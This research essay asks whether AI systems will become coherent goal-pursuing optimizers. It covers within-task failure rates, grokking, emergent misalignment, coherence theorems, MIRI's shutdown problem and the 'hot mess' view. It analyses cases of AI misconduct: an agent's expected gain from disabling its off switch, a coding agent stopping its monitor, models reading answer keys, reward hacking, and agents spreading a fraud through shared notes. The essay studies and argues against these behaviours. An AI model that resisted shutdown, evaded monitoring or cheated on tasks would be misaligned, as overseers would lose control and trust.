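It is hard to tell from METR's data whether an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is the same for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. His proposal implies that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it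 was between a sixth and a quarter.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls over the course of a task for every model, and falls even faster for humans. But this could be an effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 50% of the time. It will get through the first hour of 70% of all tasks, the second hour of 76% of those that remain, and the third hour of 81%. The agent seems to get more reliable, but only because easy tasks make up a growing share of those it hasn't yet failed.

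Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that time-horizon curves alone can't rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task. He suggests comparing repeated runs. If the risk per hour is constant, an agent should succeed on both of two one-hour attempts as often as it succeeds on one two-hour task. In an early release of METR's data, the results for five frontier models implied more double successes than a constant risk would produce. Under Zhao's assumptions, either the risk rises during a task or the time humans take is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

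This uncertainty matters most for very reliable work. Hamilton compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, and one gave a 99% time horizon a twentieth as long as the other's. Thresholds that require 99% reliability may therefore be much further away than the popular charts suggest, and we can't tell from the data how much further.

### Hidden progress during training

Grokking is the best-known sudden change within a single training run. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022, after training small networks on problems such as modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon memorized their training examples but kept failing on new ones. After a long period of training without apparent progress, they began to answer the new ones correctly.

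In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that one of these networks had learned to add by treating numbers as rotations around a circle, using a small set of frequencies. They tracked how well the network performed with only those frequencies, and how much worse its answers to the training examples became without them. Both measures rose steadily before the network's test score jumped. By then the network had already learned the general method, and the jump came as it discarded its memorized answers.

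Signs of grokking were therefore measurable before it happened, but Nanda and colleagues needed to understand the method the network eventually learned to know what to measure. Nobody could have used these two measures to warn of an ability whose mechanism was still unknown.

Abrupt learning also occurs in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models each saved 154 times during training. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never learned the skill.

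The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. When the researchers transferred the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability, so it already had most of what it needed. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky expected for science, where a system gains little until it acquires the last piece.

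The example is very small, since the largest model had 410 million parameters and each main test used a single prompt. The saved copies were up to 1,000 training steps apart, so a jump could have taken as much as 0.7% of the run. But the example helps explain how sudden and smooth learning can coexist. If a model learns thousands of skills in separate jumps at different times, its average performance can rise smoothly.

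Baherwani and colleagues describe the timing of these jumps as random, but *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, claims to predict it. Its rule, fitted to five Pythia models, predicted when an ability would appear in six others with a median error of 5%. A version that needs less computation used a single attention score taken 0.36% of the way through training, when the ability was still at its starting level, and had a median error of 12.8%. Such a score would give advance warning of the ability, but five of the six test models were variants of Pythia trained on a cleaned version of the same data, so the result needs testing on much less similar models and on more complex abilities.

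### Steady averages and sudden records

The difference between averages and individual skills also appears across generations of models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the best score reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* page (2026). That gain of about 16 points a year is only slightly faster than the trend Epoch gives since September 2024, about 14 points a year.

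Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, suggest much more abrupt progress. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, humans solve all of the environments, but the best model scored only 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Over the same period, the Epoch trend would have added only about seven points to the index.

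Much of the contrast comes from the scale. A test score can't fall below zero, so it doesn't show progress among models that are all far too weak for the test. If we treat the ARC scores as success rates, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were 1 to 199 in March, about 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled every month in both periods. Extending the March-to-July trend would have predicted a September score of 60% to 66%, depending on the starting date in March. The three scores don't show a sudden break, though they are too few to establish a law, and nobody could have calculated the trend before July.

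The software around a model can also produce a jump. On the day Astra launched, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. Forecasters therefore have to allow for improvements in how people use a model.

An overall index doesn't show which test will rise this quickly next. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, looked for earlier signs using simple, computer-generated tests of adaptability and other abilities used in long tasks. Besides the adaptability test, three others had correlations above 0.8 with results on SWE-bench. One test of about ten steps correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds of steps.

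If this holds up, researchers could cheaply track an ability while scores on the full task are still close to zero. But the predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars, which make it easier for a prediction to count as correct. The researchers call their results preliminary and say they need to test more models on more tasks. A stronger test would be to publish a forecast while every available model still fails the full task.

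### From abilities to goals

These studies suggest that abilities often grow from component skills that improve gradually, that some components appear suddenly, and that strict scoring and long tasks make both kinds of change look more abrupt. They do not show how goals develop. Abilities are easier to track because ability tests have correct answers, so researchers can give partial credit for getting close. Researchers have no accepted way to measure how close a model is to having a goal that holds across situations.

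Research on emergent misalignment addresses the question somewhat more directly. In 2025, researchers found that training a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They could cause it by adding just one adjustable direction to a model's internal calculations. That direction turned sharply within a short period of training, and the turn corresponded to a rapid change in the model's behaviour.

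The turn was measurable, but it is more useful for explaining the change than for predicting it, because Turner and colleagues found it by studying models they had already made misaligned. Their small addition was also much easier to monitor than the billions of values that change in an ordinary training run. As with grokking, researchers would need to know what to look for before they could use the turn as a warning.

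Broad misalignment carries over from one context to another, as a goal held across situations would, but a model can give bad advice about medicine and money without trying to achieve anything by it. The researchers' result shows that a general disposition can appear abruptly during a short period of extra training, which makes a sudden change in goals more plausible. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a change, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data. It also doesn't test the sharp left turn, which concerns alignment failing as capabilities spread.

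A system's reliability at each step affects how much it could achieve if it had a dangerous goal, because long plans require many steps to succeed. At 90% reliability per step, its plans would usually fail within about seven steps, while at 99.9% many plans of several hundred steps would succeed. The harm could therefore increase suddenly even if the system had had the goal for years. If it had no such goal, the same improvement would only make it better at the work people gave it.

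## When the theory of ideal agents begins to apply

Rising reliability can also change what an agent has reason to do. Suppose an agent has a task worth 10 to it, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, in which case it gets 0. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. It could try to disable the switch, which costs 1 and takes five steps, each of which works with probability r. All five steps work with probability r⁵, and success removes a 0.3 chance of losing 10. The gain from trying is therefore

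gain = 3r⁵ − 1

This turns positive near r = 0.80. The table compares an exact maximizer with a noisy agent whose valuation of each option varies between attempts. The variation has a spread of 1 in the random-utility model that researchers fit to language models' choices.

| Reliability per step | Gain from trying | Exact maximizer | Noisy agent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.77 | never tries | 29% of the time |
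| 0.70 | −0.50 | never tries | 36% |
| 0.80 | −0.02 | never tries | 50% |
| 0.81 | +0.05 | always tries | 51% |
| 0.90 | +0.77 | always tries | 71% |
| 0.99 | +1.85 | always tries | 90% |

When its skill rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the exact maximizer goes from never touching the switch to always trying to disable it, though its goal is the same.

This calculation applies to a trained network only if the network chooses actions by their predicted results and estimates the probabilities of those results roughly correctly. The network must also think of disabling the switch, and value the finished task about as much when considering the switch as when working. A language model that does whatever task it receives but has no stake in the outcome would not meet these conditions, because no outcome is worth 10 to it. It also matters how far ahead the agent cares about outcomes. As Grace points out,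 someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

Coherence arguments, if sound, would make it unnecessary to check these conditions. They hold that any sufficiently capable system must look like an expected-utility maximizer, because otherwise it could be exploited by something like a money pump. The theory would then apply to the system regardless of its internal workings. Two objections have weakened this argument the most.

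### Any behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made one of them in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He accepts that people shouldn't expect to notice exploitable mistakes in a superintelligent agent, but argues that this reveals almost nothing about what the agent will do. For any agent at all, you can write down a utility function over complete histories of the world:

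U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A utility function can give an agent the maximum score of 1 at every step just for behaving as it does. A robot that constantly twitches maximizes such a function, and nobody can pump money out of it. An agent that never touches its off switch also maximizes one, as does an agent that always smashes the switch.

The construction works because two histories are never quite the same, so no choice has to be consistent with any other. In a later essay, Grace gives the more ordinary example of paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped you, because you may have wanted to visit Paris and come back. The theory constrains behavior more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be limited to snapshots.

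Shah says a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, if it contained an excellent model of the world that never affected its movements. He agrees that nobody would build one, but then the reason to expect goals is an empirical fact about what people build, not the theorem. He does expect an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple.

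*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that this is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) gives the fullest account of that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, while forecasts depend on probability. Coherence might make some behaviours much more likely even if it rules none out.

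She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Her example is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you had at $5. An observer could say the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose that internally it prefers both better memberships and saving your money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

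Grace expects such repairs to produce something close to the starting point with less internal conflict. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on about 12. It is much less likely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. It should also get more balls, since it wastes less effort working against itself. But she notes that the pressure toward coherence can't be overwhelming, since humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and many still violate the independence axiom when choosing between the gambles in the Allais paradox.

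Her reply seems right, and training strengthens it. A company that scores an agent on whether the software works is rewarding outcomes. An agent that preferred some intricate pattern of wasted steps would score badly, so Shah's odder utility functions are unlikely in practice. But this argument is still weaker than the shortcut people wanted, because such training is good evidence that an agent will care about finishing its present task and much poorer evidence that it will care about anything afterwards.

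### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. Writers on AI risk cite theorems for the claim that agents who can't be represented as expected-utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley checks the cited theorems and finds that none of them establishes the claim.

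The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

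Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves. Gustafsson uses them to argue about what rationality requires. Writers on AI need a different claim, that advanced machines will in fact satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley thinks that claim fails for the completeness axiom.

An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. In the money pump against you, you hold the egg and someone offers to swap it for the album. You have no preference against the swap, so you might accept. If they then offer you the egg back, minus a dollar, you might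 accept that too and end up with something worse than you started with.

You can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

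In the shutdown example, the agent's preferences were complete because I assigned a 10 to finishing and a 0 to being switched off. An agent with a preferential gap between those outcomes needn't prefer to give something up for a better chance of finishing. It might still interfere with the switch, since a gap permits either choice, but the theory would no longer give us reason to expect it to.

A reply to the essay called its title "straightforwardly wrong" and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways to build Dutch-book arguments. The complaint about the title is partly about the definition of "coherence theorem". If the term covers any theorem that derives expected utility from sensible-looking conditions, then there are several. The other complaint misplaces the burden of proof, at least for forecasting. Thornley only needs to show that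 the threat of exploitation gives advanced agents little reason to close any gaps in their preferences, not that they will have such gaps.

A better reply is that his policy may fill the gaps in the agent's ranking anyway. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent behaves exactly as if it ranked the album above the egg minus a dollar. As it turned down more offers, it would rule out more options, and its choices might come to look like those of an agent with a complete ranking. How far this went would depend on which offers it received and in what order. Even so, the agent's history would matter more than a fixed set of values, and anyone predicting its response to a switch would have to know that history.

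Researchers could look for gaps in the preferences of present models. Mazeika and colleagues took GPT-4o to be indifferent between $3,000 and a car, but it might equally have had a preferential gap between the two. Raising the offer by $10 would help distinguish these cases, since an indifferent model should then slightly prefer the money, while a model with a gap might still have no preference. The test would need many repetitions because models' answers are noisy.

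### Ngo asks for a prediction

Ngo didn't press either of these objections in 2021. In his second session with Yudkowsky, he asked why anyone should trust the theory so much.

Ngo began with recursive self-improvement, on which Yudkowsky had once placed great weight. Deep learning had since produced powerful systems without it. Ngo thought this showed that even powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world, and he suspected the same would be true of consequentialism. Yudkowsky answered that you can infer very little from messiness unless you can say which direction it will push things, and Ngo replied that it pushes them away from the abstraction.

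Yudkowsky thought his own mistake had been of a different kind. He compared it to a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company's ideas about scaling may have been good, but something else decided the outcome first. Ngo replied that an argument like this has a hidden premise, which is that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. If that premise is false, he said, the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky conceded the point and added that it is good technique to state such premises.

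The shutdown example can illustrate both problems. Suppose the agent's owners notice every failed attempt and switch it off at once. Trying is then worth 10r⁵ − 1 instead of 7 + 3r⁵ − 1, and it beats leaving the switch alone only when r is above about 0.96. The original calculation left out this complication, but a revised one can include it, as Yudkowsky would expect. Ngo worries about cases that no change to the numbers can fix, such as a network that never takes the switch into account or stops pursuing the task when the conversation ends.

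Ngo then asked for a successful prediction made using expected utility theory, and suggested looking in economics. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as deeper evidence, because creatures that evolution had trained to run around the savannah also went to the Moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions, not things the theory could explain afterwards. Yudkowsky said such predictions tend to be few, because people have usually noticed the theory's consequences already. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex, but nobody gives it credit for that. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that if a rule stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it.

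Ngo thought that any theory could be made to fit what everyone already knows, and that people are very prone to overrate how well an elegant theory fits old data. Yudkowsky pointed out that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, so we have to reason from them as well as we can. Conclusions drawn this way deserve less confidence than ones based on better evidence, but it doesn't help to say that we should have better evidence. Ngo found it even stranger, given only two examples, that the theory hadn't been used to predict anything new about either.

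Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument in writing, in comments that open *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating two different kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory, he said, is more like arithmetic, and we shouldn't expect to discover a planet with it. He said the proper question is how we know that some real thing ends up close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He didn't have Yudkowsky's understanding of consequentialism, so being told that something followed from it was like hearing from George Soros that something followed from his theory of reflexivity. He wanted predictions for the same reason that people ask for bets, to tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor.

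Yudkowsky is right that watching a neural network can't refute expected utility theory, because the theorem would still hold if every network ever built violated its axioms. But the claim that trained networks come to resemble maximizers is empirical, so by his own distinction it needs empirical evidence. He stated the claim as an advance prediction during the session, saying that a big network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to multiply how much it values each outcome by how likely that outcome is, then use the results to divide limited resources between competing plans.

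There is now some evidence on parts of this. In *Utility Engineering*, the larger a language model was, the more closely its valuation of a gamble matched the expected utility of the possible outcomes, which fits the claim about weighing outcomes. The evidence so far is less favorable to the claim about allocating resources, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models put no more effort into earning outcomes they preferred. Yudkowsky could say that these models don't yet solve enough novel problems, but he didn't say how many would be enough, so this result is only weak evidence against him.

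### What each forecast asks of the theory

If coherent optimization arrives suddenly, the theory has to be ready beforehand, and tests on weak systems can't show whether it is correct. An exact maximizer at r = 0.70 and a network with no interest in switches both leave the switch alone, so a researcher who tests them will see the same good behaviour. People would have to rely on the mathematics and Yudkowsky's two examples, or find a way to tell from a network's internals whether it already values the task in the way assumed in the sum. On this forecast, Ngo's complaint is fair, but there may not be time to address it.

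If coherent goal pursuit emerges gradually, people can test the theory on intermediate systems and may find it wrong. In his planned comments on the debate, Shah was in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems that produce such plans. He expected the shallow rules of thumb in AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to consequentialist reasoning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, intermediate systems should behave something like the noisy agent in the table, and the theory has implications for that agent beyond how often it tries.

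Suppose researchers vary the chance of shutdown while keeping r at 0.90. With the same spread of 1, the noisy agent should try to disable the switch 39% of the time when that chance is 0.1, 71% when it is 0.3 and 92% when it is 0.5. A model that interferes with switches out of habit, perhaps because it was trained on many stories about rebellious robots, would do so about equally often in all three cases. Raising the penalty for disabling the switch should likewise reduce attempts by an agent that weighs the penalty, but have little effect on a model acting out of habit. This is roughly the kind of prediction Ngo was asking for, because people could write down the expected pattern before running the test. The test works only if the model treats the stated chances as accurate, and a model that infers it is being tested may respond to that instead.

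If greater capability never brings coherent optimization, people will need different models of how AI systems behave. Grace sketches such a world in her 2022 essay, where one AI tries to make Walmart profitable and another tries to direct traffic. Each plans and forecasts like someone doing that job, without looking for ways to control everything that might affect the result. To predict what such a system will do, you would study which habits its training instilled and what triggers them. It might still disable a switch. For example, a coding agent might have learned to stop any process that interrupts a long job, and it might mistake the program that monitors it for one of these. Calculating what the agent gains by stopping the monitor wouldn't help you predict this. The remedy would be to change its training or take away its permission to stop processes.

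The theory could still matter in that world, because someone could write a program that scores outcomes explicitly and uses a language model only to propose plans and estimate the odds. Shah's exception would then apply, since the utility function would be in the code.

### What the unsolved shutdown problem would show

MIRI spent years trying to design an ideal agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it, and never found a design it considered satisfactory. The obvious fix is to reward the agent for being switched off, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If it is too low, the agent still gains by disabling the switch. If it is 12, and the agent expects 10.6 from continuing its work, the agent would rather be switched off. It will cause its own shutdown even if doing so reduces the reward by 1, because the remaining 11 is still more than 10.6.

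When each kind of interference costs 1, even a perfectly reliable agent will attempt neither kind if the payment s is between about 6.7 and 11.4. But a more capable agent can probably interfere at a lower cost. At a cost of 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1, and at zero cost only a payment of exactly 10 works. The designers would then have to match the payment to the value of each task almost exactly. An agent with a payment of exactly 10 also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it wouldn't spend anything to repair a broken one.

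If coherent goal pursuit emerges abruptly, MIRI's failure is very bad news, because nobody would know how to make the first system the theory applied to accept an off switch, and there would be no earlier versions to practise on. The failure still wouldn't show that the problem is impossible to solve. A few people worked on it for some years, and a search for the right utility function leaves out agents with preferential gaps, which don't have one.

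If coherence emerges gradually, the failure is closer to a warning about where present methods will stop working. A crude reward for being shut down might work well on systems that find it hard to interfere, then less well with each generation as the range of rewards that work narrows. Researchers could measure this decline. Developers who saw it could keep an agent's concerns short-term, or try to train in a preferential gap between finishing a task and being switched off, while their systems still tolerated mistakes.

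If AI systems never become coherent optimizers, we can learn little about trained networks from the failure to solve MIRI's shutdown problem. The problem is hard because it involves an agent that values shutdown and success on one scale and acts on tiny differences between them. A model that has learned to stop when told to may do so without comparing the two. Its developers would then need evidence that it will also stop in situations unlike its training, which a solution to MIRI's problem wouldn't have provided.

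## Whether the incoherence of present systems is reassuring

Present AI systems are much less coherent than the agents in MIRI's shutdown problem, and people find this reassuring for two reasons. The first is that incoherence protects us now, because a system that misbehaves in one attempt probably won't continue the same misconduct in the next. The second is that today's incoherence is evidence that later systems will be incoherent too. Either could be true without the other. Incoherence could protect us now, for example, even if it is no evidence about later systems.

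### Accidents and long schemes

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thinks a misaligned AI is more likely to act inconsistently than to pursue one wrong goal, and compares the risks to industrial accidents and misinformation. He observed that when the language models of 2023 did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. Their mistakes made little sense and depended on small details of wording or on chance.

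Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This could kill many people, but the AI wouldn't obstruct the rescue, because it has no aim that the rescue threatens. One of the researchers, replying to critics, argued that this is a much better position to be in, since any goal the model picks up by mistake will differ between instances and change over time.

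Suppose a fraud takes ten separate sessions, and in each one an AI has a 20% chance of working towards it. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it does so in all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Inconsistency gives no such protection against harm that takes only one session. If an AI deletes the wrong database in 1 session out of 100,000, a company that runs a million sessions will lose about ten databases.

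Inconsistency can also make a model's good behaviour less dependable. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model then became more likely to break rules, and its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The paper also cites research in which models complied more readily with harmful requests the further they had drifted from their usual persona. The Gemma results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model can pass a safety test in a fresh conversation and then misbehave after repeated setbacks.

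### How much harm an incoherent system can do

A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* took him to assume that an agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent of the two. To show that this is false, the commenter rewrote part of the essay from the point of view of amoebas. The amoebas conclude that they have little to fear from humans, who are much less consistent than they are, but humans kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing.

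The parody is unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who said that incoherent AI could still cause accidents. But the commenter also considered a weaker premise, that incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power suggests, and asked how anyone would know how much less. Estimates of an agent's power may already reflect its incoherence. METR's time horizons, for example, measure what agents finish, so an agent that loses track of tasks already scores lower. Discounting a 12-hour horizon for incoherence would count the incoherence twice.

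A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggested separating two meanings of "coherence". Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Absolute coherence is how much the system can bring together for a task. A nematode, a tiny worm, may have more relative coherence than a human, but humans are much more dangerous to orcas. Error-incoherence is a share of a system's error, so it can't measure absolute coherence, which matters more for how much harm a system could do.

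Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought that human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI takeover. People have overthrown governments while quarrelling with their allies and changing their minds about what they wanted. The protection that incoherence offers therefore depends on present systems also being weak, and it shrinks as they become more capable, even if they stay just as incoherent.

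### Coherence from scaffolds and groups

A system's coherence can also come from outside the model. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a company's internal rules may let many inconsistent people pursue a more coherent goal than any of them could alone. If so, he wrote, builders of large AI systems might do better to get many models working together than to make each one more powerful. The simplest scaffold for coherence gives the model a written copy of its goal before every step, so the system depends less on the model's memory.

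Voting is another method. Agents often can't average their finished attempts as they could exam answers, but several instances can vote on an action before any of them takes it. Suppose each instance chooses the right next step 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and a plan needs 20 right steps in a row:

| Instances voting | Majority right on one step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
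| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 30% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 92% |

The benefit would be smaller if the instances tended to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model probably would.

Voting strengthens whatever most instances would choose. If 20% of them would choose a harmful step, a vote among five reduces the chance of taking it to 6%. If 60% would choose it, the vote raises the chance to 68%. Voting may therefore suppress a strange aim found in a few instances, but it will amplify a fault that training has given to most of them. Cheating to get a higher score could be such a fault, because training may reward it every time. Hägele and colleagues likewise think that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than a coherent optimizer.

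Shared notes can remove the protection in the fraud example. If the first session starts the fraud and the other nine follow its notes, the chance of completing it could approach 20%, instead of 1 in 10 million. Models given the record of a drifting agent often drift too, so a bad aim might spread this way. A group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Tests of a single model can miss this risk.

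### What today's systems imply about later ones

Coherent optimization could come suddenly, gradually or never, and the incoherence of present systems is evidence about which will happen only to the extent that it fits one of these forecasts better than the others. So far, more capable models persist for longer and have fewer preference cycles, but their errors still vary, and nobody has clearly observed them carrying goals from one situation to another.

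Suppose this evidence had a probability of 0.8 if coherence comes suddenly, because systems would look incoherent until they acquired the last piece. Suppose it had a probability of 0.6 if coherence comes gradually, because clearer early forms might have appeared by now, and 0.9 if it never comes. These figures are invented. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting chance by the probability of the evidence, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

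| Forecast | Starting chance | Probability of the evidence | Product | Updated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 33% | 0.8 | 0.27 | 35% |
| Gradual | 33% | 0.6 | 0.20 | 26% |
| Never | 33% | 0.9 | 0.30 | 39% |

The chance that coherence comes later, whether suddenly or gradually, falls only from 67% to 61%. For it to fall to 10%, the evidence would have to be 18 times as likely if coherence never comes as if it does. With these figures, the evidence is only about 1.3 times as likely.

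A trend would be more informative than a snapshot, because only the gradual forecast implies a rise. Suppose researchers had a good measure of coherent optimization and followed it over five generations of models. Let the probability of a clear rise be 0.7 under the gradual forecast and 0.1 under each of the others. Seeing a rise would increase the combined chance from 61% to 85%. Seeing no rise would lower it to 53%, mainly by reducing the chance of the gradual forecast from 26% to 11%.

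No number of flat results would bring the combined chance below 47%, because flat results are equally likely under the sudden forecast and the forecast that coherence never comes. Only other evidence could distinguish those two forecasts. For example, supporters of the sudden view could name in advance a capability level at which they expect coherence to appear. If a system then passed that level without becoming coherent, that would be evidence against the sudden forecast.

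### A flat trend that is hard to read

Researchers don't have such a measure, but they have tracked a narrower property for two years. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve work such as web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the outcome consistency for that task is

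(2p − 1)²

A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, which makes their attempts vary more. In an update, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

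This may not support the forecast that capability doesn't bring coherence, because the score depends on accuracy. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task scores 0.64. If it improves to 50%, its score falls to 0, and at 90% it is back to 0.64. On the tracker's leaderboard, the least accurate agent (17%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50% accuracy has 0.55. A flat trend in this score could therefore hide a large change in how reliably models complete tasks.

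The score also depends only on whether attempts succeed, not on what an agent is trying to achieve when an attempt fails. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that don't match what its user intended. Their results are a good reason to doubt that accuracy alone will make agents dependable, but only weak evidence about coherent optimization.

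### What developers select for

Consistency may have improved little because developers don't seem to have explicitly targeted it yet. Princeton points out that safety and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its success rate) have improved noticeably, and treats this as evidence that deliberate optimization works. If developers start targeting consistency too, it may improve faster than it has over the past two years.

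Commercial pressure will probably make AI systems more coherent. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that training and the market both select for intelligence multiplied by coherence. Suppose one model has an ability of 100 but applies only 30% of it coherently, while another has an ability of 60 and applies 80%. Their effective abilities are 30 and 48, so customers will prefer the less intelligent model. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might apply a similar pressure, keeping extra intelligence only when an animal uses it to increase its fitness. His raters had judged living creatures to be far more coherent than machine learning models of the same intelligence.

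Researchers have begun to train for stable conduct directly. The 2025 paper *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* tested models that played assigned characters in conversations of 10 to 60 utterances. As conversations grew longer, the lines of models trained with reinforcement learning stayed equally consistent with their characters or became more so, while models trained by supervised or imitation-based methods tended to drift. Size alone wasn't enough, since larger models without reinforcement learning of this kind, including one with 70 billion parameters, struggled to stay consistent in conversations about mental health.

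Jhaveri and colleagues describe other work from 2025 and 2026 on training models to give the same response when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, to have a particular character, or to keep a stable persona. They expect the pressure toward coherence to grow as tasks get longer, because agents will have to respond sensibly to more setbacks. Working in groups adds to this pressure, because each agent must be predictable enough for the others to plan around.

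Keeping a model's behaviour stable is still an unsolved problem. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that as a conversation went on, seven models kept describing their assigned personas consistently, but their behaviour expressed strong and moderate personas less and less. So a model's description of itself is a poor test of whether training for stability has worked.

This kind of selection mainly favours persistence and predictable behaviour, which could make AI safer. If an assistant is consistently honest, for example, its behaviour in tests is a better guide to what it will do elsewhere. But Jhaveri and colleagues note that training for consistency can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones. If a model has learned to cheat on difficult tasks, making it more consistent may make it cheat more reliably.

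One of the *Hot Mess* researchers objected that companies are trying to reduce total error, and put no meaningful pressure on the share that comes from variance. If that continues, failures could become much rarer while the remaining ones stay as varied as they are now. Selection by developers is therefore a strong reason to expect more persistence, but a weaker reason to expect errors that all point towards one wrong goal.

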